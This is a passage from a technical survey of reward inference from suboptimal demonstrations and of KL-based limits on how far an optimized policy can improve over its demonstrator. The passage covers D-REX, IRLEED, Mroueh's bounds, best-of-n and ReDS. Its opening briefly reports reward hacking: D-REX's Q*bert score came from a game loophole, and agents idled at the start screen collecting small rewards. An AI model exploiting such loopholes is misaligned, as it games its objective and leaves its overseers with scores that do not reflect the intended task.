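The control beat the best D-REX recording in three of the seven games, so part of the gain in those games may come from surviving longer. D-REX's huge Q\*bert score came from a known loophole in the game. For each Atari game, the researchers also added recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last, because without them, agents sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. Each method's score is from the best of three training runs as measured by the true reward, and a user without access to that reward could not tell which run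 was best. These 2019 results show that training on a learned reward can produce a policy much better than the demonstrator, but they don't show that rankings alone account for the whole gain.

### How suboptimal the demonstrator must be

The D-REX paper also proves the sufficient condition for improvement mentioned under the first check. Let J\* be the highest possible true return and J_D the average return of the recordings. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learned policy is certain to beat J_D if

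J\* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

As before, ε is the largest error of the inferred reward in any state. ε_Φ is the largest difference, across features, between a feature's discounted total under the learned policy and its discounted total under the truly optimal policy. Because of the limit on the weights, the two policies' inferred returns differ by at most ε_Φ. Errors in the reward can add at most ε/(1 − γ) for each policy. The learned policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most the right-hand side.

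With γ = 0.9 and a reward error of 0.02, the second term is 2 × 0.02/0.1 = 0.4. Even if the learned policy matches the optimal policy's features exactly, the demonstrator's shortfall must exceed 0.4 for the guarantee to apply. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 10, so 0.4 is 4 percent of the maximum. The guarantee doesn't cover a demonstrator that falls short by 0.3, but it does cover one that falls short by 2, provided that ε_Φ is below 1.6.

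A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet, even if the learned policy is no better, because the theorem limits the policy's distance from the optimum and a worse demonstrator is further below it. This assumes a fixed reward error, but bad demonstrations often make the reward harder to infer. The condition is also hard to check in practice because both J\* and ε depend on the true reward, so a user has to estimate them from other evidence.

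### Using several demonstrators

Different people make different mistakes, and Kim and colleagues use this to narrow down the reward without requiring any demonstrator to be optimal. Someone declares for each demonstrator k an upper bound ε_k on its shortfall from the optimum. If d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a reward r remains possible only when

r · (d − d_k) ≤ ε_k for every occupancy measure d that some policy can produce.

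A linear program can check this with a value function v. The first constraint is v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, where s′ is the next state, so v(s) is an upper limit on the return from s. The second is (1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for each demonstrator k, where s₀ is the starting state. The learner keeps only rewards that satisfy all these constraints.

A second demonstrator, even a mediocre one, can help rule out a wrong reward if it makes a different mistake. Suppose all rewards in the four-action example lie between 0 and 1. The original demonstrator falls short by 0.432, which is its declared bound. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for everything else fits that bound, because the demonstrator would fall short by only 0.4. Suppose the second demonstrator chooses C and D half the time each. Its true average is 0.6, so its declared bound is 0.4. It would fall short by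 1 under the A-only reward, which exceeds its bound and rules that reward out.

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by a gap, the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall under any reward not yet ruled out. They prove two bounds on this gap, assuming that the declared bounds don't exclude the true reward.

The first applies when a weighted average of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behavior. If the average has occupancy measure d̄ and declared bound ε̄, and the optimal policy has occupancy measure d\*, the gap is at most ‖d̄ − d\*‖₁ + ε̄, where the first term sums the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. The learner can use whichever weighted average gives the lowest total.

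The second theorem requires enough variety among demonstrators, but none has to be near-optimal. For each wrong reward under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, there must be a reward r′ under which that policy is optimal, and a demonstrator whose shortfall under r′ is within δ of its declared bound. Moving from r′ to the wrong reward must also raise the optimal policy's return by more than the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds its bound, which rules out that reward. If every such reward can be ruled out this way, the gap is at most δ. Loose bounds weaken the argument, because a demonstrator whose shortfall is well below its bound rules out few rewards.

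Even a gap of zero doesn't guarantee a useful reward, because a constant reward satisfies all the constraints. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards that satisfy them, the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy known to be worse.

They also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking estimators can keep a constant error even when the bound in the first theorem is arbitrarily small. Their maximum-entropy example combines one nearly perfect demonstrator with many others that always take the wrong action. Likelihood adds up the evidence from all of them, so enough bad demonstrators outweigh the good one. Their ranking example has one good, two mediocre and one bad demonstrator. The good and mediocre demonstrators all rank above the bad one, but no ranking compares the good one with the mediocre two, and the estimator puts all the reward on the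 action that the mediocre two prefer. Both examples are constructed. Kim's method avoids the error because someone has declared one demonstrator nearly optimal.

In a grid world with 20 hidden shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each successive demonstrator instead knew more shortcuts, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

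A second experiment trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers to arithmetic problems that require five tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. The model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool in 70.2 percent of cases on average, compared with 32.3 percent for maximum entropy. However, the baseline answer consisted entirely of placeholders, so the selection rule directly penalized the mistake that all five demonstrators made. Mistakes that are harder to describe in advance would be a tougher test. Both experiments evaluate the reward, not a policy trained on it.

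Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate the quality of each demonstrator instead of asking someone to declare it. In a single state, their model, called IRLEED, is

π_i(a) ∝ exp(c_i · (r(a) + b_i(a))),

where r is the shared true reward, b_i is demonstrator i's bias and c_i its precision. The learner fits all three to recordings labeled by source.

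Adding any function to r and subtracting it from every b_i leaves the predictions unchanged, so the demonstrations alone can't determine r. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalize large biases, which pushes whatever the demonstrators have in common into r. This treats individual quirks as mistakes and shared habits as aims. If every driver in a dataset speeds, the r that IRLEED learns will tend to reward speeding. The paper accordingly does not guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward.

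It does show that, when each demonstrator supplies the same number of recordings, ordinary maximum-entropy inference on the pooled recordings performs only as well as the average demonstrator. In a simulated moon-landing task with imprecise, biased demonstrators, the offline version of IRLEED reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return, while the method it extends reached 0.81. With clean demonstrations it reached 0.98. The extra model helped when there were individual errors to remove.

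### Learning biases where the reward is known

If the demonstrator's aim is known in some tasks, a learner can identify the mistakes there and look for the same ones in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's behavior from a map and its rewards. They then froze the network and adjusted the unknown rewards on other maps until its predictions matched the demonstrator's behavior. The method assumes the demonstrator plans the same way in both sets of tasks.

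The tests used simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, on 7,000 maps with known rewards and 1,000 without. Optimal planning for the inferred rewards earned 89.5 percent of the maximum on average. The same network earned 79.7 percent when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67.0 percent when trained to assume optimality. A version without known rewards, which started from a near-optimal planner and adjusted it along with the rewards, earned about 86 percent.

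The neural planner introduced errors of its own. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner built on the correct assumption of optimality reached 98.1 percent, while the learned planner reached 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the error from approximating the planner outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That is too pessimistic for demonstrators whose biases are unknown, since the exact planner averaged only 71.9 percent across all demonstrators. But few applications have thousands of tasks with known rewards, and people may well have different biases in different tasks.

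A learned bias model will never be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The construction changes the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The paper also shows that if the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most proportional to the average KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model. Many simulated biases behaved this way in the paper's experiments, so improving a roughly correct model of the demonstrator is usually worthwhile.

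### When the equipment causes the mistakes

Sometimes the demonstrator knows what to do but cannot show it. A joystick may move a robot arm in only one plane at a time, so the operator makes several separate movements where the robot could make one smooth one. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) infer a reward from the states in recordings of such demonstrations and ignore the actions. The reward measures progress through the task, and they estimate it for states missing from the recordings by interpolating over time. The robot can then explore shorter routes to the same goal. A real arm trained this way finished the task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than with behavior cloning.

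This works only if the operator's states show the aim even where the actions do not. If the operator took a detour to avoid a glass, the robot might treat the detour as a mistake, skip it and knock the glass over. The reported speedup is also measured against a cloned policy, not against what the operator could achieve with better controls.

A combined movement that the joystick cannot produce has probability zero under the demonstrator. A policy anchored to the demonstrator's action probabilities could therefore never make that movement, however accurate the reward. The D-REX theorem does not have this restriction, because it requires the learner and demonstrator to share states but not actions.

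### These gains came without an anchor

T-REX and D-REX trained their policies online for 50 million frames in each Atari game, using proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update moves the policy but not how far the policy ends up from the demonstrator. Li's robot also learned by exploring. Syed and Schapire's learner and Shah's planner optimized without a penalty for distance from the demonstrator, and IRLEED used online and offline versions of an imitation algorithm that learns reward and policy together. None of these results is evidence of how much a policy kept close to its demonstrator can improve on it.

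Added information can still improve the reward that an anchored learner infers, but the anchor affects the guarantee through ε_Φ. In the four-action example, suppose the only feature is the true reward and the learner infers it without error. At β = 0.2, the anchored policy earns 0.720, so ε_Φ is 0.280 and the demonstrator's shortfall of 0.432 exceeds it by 0.152. With the tighter constraint of β = 1, the inferred reward is equally good, but the policy earns only 0.601. The margin shrinks to 0.033, less than a quarter of what it was at β = 0.2.

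## Working out the largest gain a constraint allows

We assume here that the inferred reward is exactly right. The constraint still limits how far the policy can move from the demonstrator, and we can calculate the largest improvement possible within a given distance. The results below are upper bounds on improvement, and showing that the new policy is no worse than the demonstrator takes different arguments. To keep the calculations simple, we use π_D as the reference policy rather than a cloned copy.

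### A ceiling from the range of rewards

In a single state, the gain over the demonstrator is Σ_a (π(a) − π_D(a)) · r(a). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the gain unchanged. Let R be the range of rewards, the highest minus the lowest, and subtract the midpoint of that range. Every adjusted reward then lies between −R/2 and R/2, so

gain ≤ (R/2) · Σ_a |π(a) − π_D(a)| = R · TV,

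where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that TV is at most √(KL/2). Together these give

gain ≤ R · √(KL(π ‖ π_D)/2).

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the bound in this form for language models. The ceiling grows with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the ceiling takes four times the divergence.

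In the four-action example, rewards run from 0.2 to 1.0, so R is 0.8. At β = 0.5, the anchored policy takes A 49 percent of the time, B 45, C 4 and D 2. Its average reward rises from 0.568 to 0.633 at a divergence of 0.065 nats, a gain of 0.065 against a bound of 0.144. At β = 0.1, the average reaches 0.814 at 1.05 nats, a gain of 0.246 against a bound of 0.579. The second bound is useless because even a policy that always played D, the action with the highest reward, would gain only 0.432.

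Most of the slack comes from the first step of the derivation, which assumes that all the probability that moves goes from the worst action to the best. At β = 0.5, about 16 percent of the probability moves, most of it from A to B, and the average improvement per unit moved is 0.41 instead of the assumed 0.8. Pinsker's inequality adds another 13 percent.

The bound can be nearly exact for other demonstrators. If a demonstrator earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, raising the success rate to 60 percent moves the policy 0.0201 nats from the demonstrator. The bound at that distance is 0.1003, and the actual gain is 0.1. So no one can improve the formula much knowing only the range of rewards. A better bound has to use information about how the demonstrator's rewards are spread within that range.

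### A ceiling from the spread of rewards

The anchored objective can never exceed β · log Z, whatever the policy. If m is the demonstrator's average reward, subtracting it from both sides and rearranging gives

gain ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_D) + β · log E_D[exp((r − m)/β)],

where E_D is the average over the demonstrator's choices. This holds for every positive β, including values that nobody used in training, so we can pick the β that makes the right-hand side smallest.

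To do that we need a limit on the last term. Rewards are called sub-Gaussian with constant σ if log E_D[exp(λ(r − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Roughly, this means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With λ = 1/β, the right-hand side becomes β · KL + σ²/(2β). It is smallest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), which gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_D)).

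In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves this bound for any policy at a finite divergence from the reference. In earlier experiments with language models, gains in the optimized reward had grown roughly with the square root of the divergence. Mroueh explains that σ depends only on the reference policy's rewards, so a better training algorithm cannot raise the bound.

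Rewards with range R are always sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, which gives the earlier bound. That value of σ matches a demonstrator who earns the lowest reward half the time and the highest the other half. The demonstrator in the example is much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.18 instead of 0.4. An upper bound on gains needs the sub-Gaussian condition only for positive λ, and the example meets it there with σ = 0.18.

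| β | Divergence (nats) | Average reward | Gain | Bound from range | Bound from spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.633 | 0.065 | 0.144 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.363 | 0.720 | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.155 |
| 0.1 | 1.047 | 0.814 | 0.246 | 0.579 | 0.263 |

The bound from the spread is close to the true gain in every row. It also gives a quick estimate before any training. For example, with a budget of 0.1 nats, this demonstrator's policy can gain at most 0.18 × √0.2, or about 0.08.

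The sub-Gaussian assumption matters most when rewards have no upper limit. Mroueh points out that learned reward models usually have none, because their last layer can output any number. For somewhat fatter tails, called sub-gamma, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the divergence. With tails fatter still, there may be no ceiling on the gain. For example, if the demonstrator's chance of earning more than t is exp(−√t), raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 to one in a thousand takes about 0.09 nats of divergence and raises the expected reward by about 10. Raising the chance of a reward above 100 million to one in a million takes only 0.01 nats and raises the expected reward by about 100.

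Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study this failure in learned rewards, where a very high score is more likely to be an error than a real opportunity. They show that limiting the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outcomes more heavily, makes the largest possible gain finite again.

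### Tasks with many steps

The performance difference lemma extends the first bound to sequences of decisions, because it writes the gain as 1/(1 − γ) times an average advantage. Within one state, that average advantage is Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_D(a|s)) · Q_D(s, a), which has the same form as the single-choice gain with Q_D in place of the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then Q_D lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). If the divergence is also at most ε in every state, the result is

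J(π) − J(π_D) ≤ R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(ε/2).

In *PIQL*, Han, Afifi and Marot (2026) state this bound for offline reinforcement learning and use it to argue that a policy can't reach the optimum under a tight limit on divergence. Their method instead restricts the policy to the demonstrator's support.

The horizon appears twice in the bound because the policy makes about 1/(1 − γ) decisions and each could change the return by as much as R_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound is 10,000 · √(ε/2) and no return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above 0.0002 nats.

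In most tasks a single action matters much less than this, since the demonstrator takes over afterwards and can often recover. We can replace R_max/(1 − γ) with the largest difference in Q_D between two actions in the same state. If that difference is 2, then ε = 0.02 gives a ceiling of 100 × 2 × 0.1 = 20, compared with 1,000 from the original formula. This requires estimating Q_D, including for actions the demonstrator rarely takes.

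Another way to tighten the bound is to treat a whole run as a single choice with the return as its reward. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the divergence between whole runs is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Over 100 undiscounted steps with ε = 0.0002 per step, the total is at most 0.02 nats. If returns range from 0 to 100, the bound on the gain is 100 × √0.01 = 10, compared with 100 from the discounted formula at γ = 0.99. If the demonstrator's returns are also sub-Gaussian with σ = 5, the bound drops to 5 × √0.04 = 1. This version is often the most practical, because a user can measure the spread of returns if the recordings include them. A stated divergence needs to specify whether it is per step or per run, because 0.02 nats per step is a very different constraint from 0.02 nats per run.

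### The exact gain of the anchored policy

The bounds above apply to any policy at a given distance. For the anchored optimum π_β, there is an exact formula. It starts from the same expression for the reward that gave the anchored solution:

r(a) = β · log(π_β(a)/π_D(a)) + β · log Z.

Averaging this over the new policy's choices gives β · KL(π_β ‖ π_D) + β · log Z. Averaging it over the demonstrator's choices gives −β · KL(π_D ‖ π_β) + β · log Z. The difference is the gain:

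gain = β · [KL(π_β ‖ π_D) + KL(π_D ‖ π_β)].

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive this identity in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The sum in brackets is known as the Jeffreys divergence. The identity requires no assumption about the range or tails of the rewards, provided the averages are finite. In the example, the two divergences at β = 0.5 are 0.0646 and 0.0655, and half their sum is 0.065. At β = 0.1 they are 1.047 and 1.414, and a tenth of their sum is 0.246.

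No policy at the same distance or closer can earn more reward than π_β. If one did, its penalty would be no larger, so its objective would be higher, but π_β already maximizes the objective. For instance, always playing B earns 0.8 at a distance of log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats, while the anchored policy at β = 0.1 earns 0.814 at 1.05 nats because it also sometimes plays D.

The gain is approximately proportional to the square root of the divergence when the policy stays close to the demonstrator, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far when they present the identity as disproving the square-root rule. When the policy moves only a little, both divergences are approximately Var/(2β²), where Var is the variance of the demonstrator's rewards. The identity then gives a gain of about Var/β, which equals √(2 · Var · KL). Mroueh's bound holds at any distance under its assumption. As the policy moves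 further away, the gain in the example falls increasingly below the square-root curve, since it can never exceed 0.432.

A demonstrator leaves more room for improvement when its reward has higher variance, because the optimizer can make the demonstrator's better choices more common. If everything the demonstrator does earns about the same reward, a nearby policy has nothing better to shift toward, even if that reward is poor.

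### Estimating the limit before training

The identity alone doesn't help with planning, because it contains the optimized policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference policy:

gain = Cov_D(r, exp(r/β)/Z).

A user can estimate this from n samples of the reference policy's behavior and their rewards r_1 to r_n. Each sample gets a weight proportional to exp(r_i/β), scaled so that the weights w_i add up to 1. The estimates are

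gain ≈ Σ w_i · r_i − (1/n) · Σ r_i

KL ≈ (Σ w_i · r_i)/β − log[(1/n) · Σ exp(r_i/β)].

Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces the curve of achievable gain against distance without any training. In tests on two language tasks, about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough. Smaller values of β needed more samples because a few high-reward samples then received most of the weight.

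With too few samples, the estimates tended to be too low and the curve stopped too early. The curve stops early because the divergence formula compares the weights with equal weights on n samples, so its value can't exceed log n. That limit is 2.3 nats for ten samples and 9.2 nats for 10,000. The estimate also can't include a reward higher than the best one sampled. In the example, if the recordings don't include a D, the estimated best achievable average is at most 0.8 instead of 1.0.

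Offline recordings seldom contain a thousand choices in the same state, so users usually have to sample from a clone of the demonstrator, which may contain errors. They could instead reweight whole runs by their returns, but if the environment is random, this also makes lucky outcomes more common, which no policy can do. The result is still a valid ceiling, apart from sampling error, but it may not be achievable.

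Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the estimated limit with the gains of trained language models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to respond safely to prompts written to elicit harmful answers. They trained each model with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant that scores each response against others to the same prompt. On the safety task, the estimated largest gain within about 9 nats was 2.764. The best GRPO run gained 2.117 and the best PPO run 2.084, both roughly a quarter less.

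The runs may have reached those gains at shorter distances, which would account for part of the shortfall. But on both tasks, the two algorithms were well below the limit at every distance tested, even after a broad search over training settings. A forecast based on the limit is therefore probably too optimistic for an ordinary training run. All these figures are scores from the reward model used in training, so they measure how well the algorithms optimized that model, not whether people would prefer the results.

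### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, came much closer to the limit. On the safety task it gained 2.722, or 98 percent of the limit. It needs no training, but it has to generate n responses for every one it returns.

The method never mentions a distance, yet n limits how far it can move. Suppose every response has a different reward and rewards vary continuously. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that a given response beats. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n draws its density is n · u^(n−1). The divergence between the two is

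∫ n · u^(n−1) · log(n · u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Many papers had used this formula as an exact value. Mroueh proves that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions that allow different responses to have the same reward, and shows when it is exact. Combined with the sub-Gaussian bound, it gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · (log n − (n − 1)/n)).

The divergence is at most 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 requires a hundred times as much sampling per answer but only about doubles the ceiling on the gain. Extra samples help more when the reward distribution has a heavier tail. Zhang and colleagues show that when the chance of a reward above t falls like exp(−t^θ), the expected best of n grows like (log n)^(1/θ), which is (log n)^2 for θ = 1/2.

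In the four-action example, best-of-10 takes B 88 percent of the time and D 10 percent. It earns 0.812 at 1.08 nats, almost the same as the anchored policy at β = 0.1, which earns 0.814 at 1.05 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats, which is too high here because only four rewards are possible and most draws tie.

Best-of-n selection can multiply an action's probability by at most n. D starts at 1 percent, so it takes 69 draws before D is more likely than not to appear among them. If the reward were wrong, the same selection would favor whichever response the reward overrates most.

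Aminian and colleagues analyze a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). As n grows, this approaches the anchored policy at that β, so a user can approximately sample from that policy without training. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares ordinary best-of-n with the anchored optimum for long outputs, in models where each token can depend on earlier ones.

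### How a poorer reference policy lowers the ceiling

The largest possible value of the anchored objective is β · log E_D[exp(r/β)], which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026) apply this result to robot control in *GEM-MPC*. Their system trains a reference policy to imitate plans saved earlier in training, some of which are outdated. Imitating a bad plan can lower the maximum for the policy anchored to that reference, so the system imitates a saved plan only when the plan's estimated value passes a test based on the same exponential average. Serra-Gomez and Moerland caution that a higher maximum doesn't guarantee a better policy.

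A policy optimized from a less skilled demonstrator can improve more and still end up worse. Suppose the demonstrator takes A and D as often as before, but B only 10 percent of the time and C 29 percent. Its average reward is 0.448. At β = 0.2, the maximum of the objective falls from 0.647 to 0.542, and the optimized policy earns 0.643 instead of 0.720. However, its gain over its own demonstrator rises from 0.152 to 0.195. Anyone choosing between datasets should therefore compare the final rewards as well as the gains.

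A lower average doesn't always mean a lower ceiling. A demonstrator who takes C 60 percent of the time and D 40 percent averages 0.52, below the original 0.568, but at β = 0.2 its ceiling is 0.822 and the anchored policy earns 0.979. Because the exponential average gives most weight to the best outcomes, an erratic demonstrator who often finds the best action can be a better anchor than a steady mediocre one.

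Tasks that a policy either passes or fails make the cost of a weak reference explicit. If the reference succeeds with probability p, the least divergence that reaches a success rate of μ is

μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the closest policy that always succeeds is the reference policy restricted to its successful outputs, which diverges from the reference by log(1/p) nats, where p is the reference's success rate. If the reference succeeds 1 percent of the time, a policy needs 1.6 nats of divergence to succeed half the time and 4.6 to succeed always. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, those requirements rise to 3.9 and 9.2. If the reference never succeeds, no finite divergence is enough for a policy to succeed, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that the anchored optimum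 in that case is the reference itself.

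## Choosing what to stay close to: action frequencies or observed actions

The ceilings so far come from constraints on action probabilities, which limit how often the policy can take D, the best action in the example, simply because the demonstrator rarely takes it. A support constraint instead forbids only the actions the demonstrator never takes and lets the policy choose freely among the rest. The policy can then improve much more, but someone has to determine which actions are in the support, and the policy may come to rely on actions with very little data.

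### What each constraint forbids

Always playing D puts the policy 4.61 nats from the demonstrator, and always playing B puts it 1.20 nats away. A KL budget of 1 nat forbids both, although it allows mixtures that include some of each. A support constraint allows both if its cutoff is below 1 percent, the demonstrator's frequency for D. It also allows always playing C, the worst action, because support depends on how often the demonstrator plays an action, not on how good the action is.

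Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline algorithm, constrains probabilities indirectly by changing the estimated values of actions. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, give the amount that it subtracts from the value of an action as

β · (π(a)/π_D(a) − 1).

This penalty, averaged over the policy's own choices, is 2.3β for a policy that always plays B and 99β for one that always plays D. At β = 0.2, the policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty multiplies each of the demonstrator's probabilities by 1 + Adv_D(a)/(2β). The probability of D rises from 1 percent to only 2 percent, compared with 6 percent under the KL penalty at the same β. The average reward is 0.650, compared with 0.720 under the KL penalty.

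For continuous actions such as steering angles, a simpler method called TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Averaged over the recordings in a state, this penalty is smallest at the demonstrator's mean action. Suppose A, B, C and D are steering angles of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees. The mean is 5.1 degrees, so the penalty is smallest at an action the demonstrator never takes. A and B receive almost the same penalty, although A is twice as common, while D receives a large one because it is far from the mean. Penalizing squared distance therefore doesn't make the policy match the demonstrator's action frequencies or restrict it to actions the demonstrator takes.

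Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connect several of these constraints with a single formula:

π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/α) · π_D(a)^(λ/α).

Here α is the weight on an entropy bonus and λ sets how much the demonstrator's frequencies matter. At λ = 0, only the support matters. At λ = α, the formula gives the KL-anchored policy with β = α. The table applies the formula to the example with α = 0.2.

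| λ | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (support only) | 6% | 25% | 1% | 68% | 0.912 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 54% | 1% | 27% | 0.794 |
| 0.2 (KL) | 29% | 64% | 1% | 6% | 0.720 |
| 0.4 | 47% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0.658 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0.537 |

In the last row, the policy does worse than the demonstrator's 0.568 even though the reward is correct. Raising λ far above α makes the policy choose the demonstrator's most frequent actions even more often than the demonstrator does, as optimizing a frequency-based reward did under the first check.

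### Why one strength may not suit every state

Singh and colleagues accept that in a single state, a probability constraint with a well-chosen strength can do as well as a support constraint, but they argue that using the same strength across many states causes problems. They call data heteroskedastic when the demonstrator's behavior varies much more in some states than in others. For example, nearly all human drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them dangerous.

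A small example shows the conflict. In an open room, the demonstrator walks away from the goal 80 percent of the time and toward it 5 percent of the time, and walking toward it is worth 0.1 more than walking away. In a corridor, the demonstrator always goes forward, but the cloned reference policy turns into the wall with 1 percent probability, and the learner wrongly values that turn at 0.1 more than going forward.

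The policy needs a β of about 0.02, by the odds formula, to walk toward the goal nine times as often as away from it, but at that β it hits the wall in the corridor 60 percent of the time. Keeping collisions below 5 percent requires a β of about 0.061, at which the policy walks toward the goal only a third as often as away from it. A support constraint with a cutoff of 3 percent solves both problems because it allows the useful move and forbids the turn.

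Singh and colleagues tested this in a maze of 24 by 16 cells, where wide rooms alternate with narrow hallways. Only reaching the goal earns a reward. The recordings cover the cells evenly. The demonstrator always moves toward the goal in the hallways, but in the rooms it moves away from it 80 percent of the time. The researchers gave neighboring cells similar observations, which makes errors in the estimated values more likely.

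Singh and colleagues trained CQL and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a method based on the exponential anchored solution, at several constraint strengths. Neither method reached the goal at any strength. With a strong constraint, the policies copied the aimless movement in the rooms, and with a weak one they hit the hallway walls more often. Singh and colleagues tuned both methods using trial runs in the maze, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures. But they designed the maze to produce this conflict, so we can't infer from it how common the conflict is in practice.

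### Differential concentrability

To measure how unevenly a policy departs from the demonstrator, Singh and colleagues define its differential concentrability:

C_diff = E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²].

D(s) is the divergence between the policy and the demonstrator in state s, and μ(s) is the share of the recordings from that state. The states s₁ and s₂ are drawn independently from those the policy visits. Suppose there are two states, each with half the recordings and half the policy's visits. If the divergence is 2 in both, C_diff is zero, even if 2 is a large divergence. If it is 4 in one state and 0 in the other, the average divergence is still 2, but C_diff is 4.

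Their theorem limits the improvement available from a uniform constraint. Let ζ be the largest loss relative to the demonstrator that a user will accept, and n the number of recorded steps. The improvement is at most the largest value of h(β)/(1 − γ)² among the strengths β that satisfy

c · √(C_diff/n)/(1 − γ)² − β · E[D(s)]/(1 − γ) ≤ ζ,

where c is a constant and h is a function that decreases as β grows. If the policy departs unevenly from the demonstrator, the first term is large and only a strong constraint satisfies the condition. A strong constraint makes h(β) small, and with it the possible improvement. The theorem already assumes that an oracle picks the best β, so better tuning cannot raise the limit.

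The limit is less firm than it sounds because its condition comes from a worst-case guarantee, and a policy outside that guarantee can still be safe. One step of the proof also applies an inequality about sums to averages and omits a factor for the number of states. That step requires the square of the average of √(D/μ) to be at least C_diff, but in the uneven two-state case the square is 2 and C_diff is 4. The theorem explains why uneven data are difficult, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate an expected improvement.

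### Reweighting the demonstrator's actions

Ordinary CQL raises the values of recorded actions in proportion to their frequency and lowers the values of actions that the current policy takes. A common bad action therefore gets a large upward push. Singh and colleagues' remedy, ReDS, applies half of the downward push to actions from a separate distribution, trained to favor actions that are common in the recordings but have a poor estimated advantage.

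In the four-action example, this distribution can be proportional to π_D(a) · exp(−Adv_D(a)/0.2), which gives 56 percent to A, 6 percent to B, 38 percent to C and almost nothing to D. When the current policy equals the demonstrator's, the upward and downward pushes of ordinary CQL cancel exactly, while the net push under ReDS raises B, lowers C and leaves A nearly unchanged. This lets the policy move away from common bad actions without weakening the penalty on actions outside the support.

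ReDS reached the goal in 80 percent of runs in the maze. Singh and colleagues also compared it with CQL on simulated ant robots in larger mazes and on robot arms that worked from camera images. The second column below is the standard deviation, across states, of the divergence between a CQL-trained policy and the demonstrator.

| Task | Variation in divergence | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze, noisy data | 18 | 55 | 73 |
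| Ant, large maze, noisy data | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Ant, medium maze, biased data | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Ant, large maze, biased data | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

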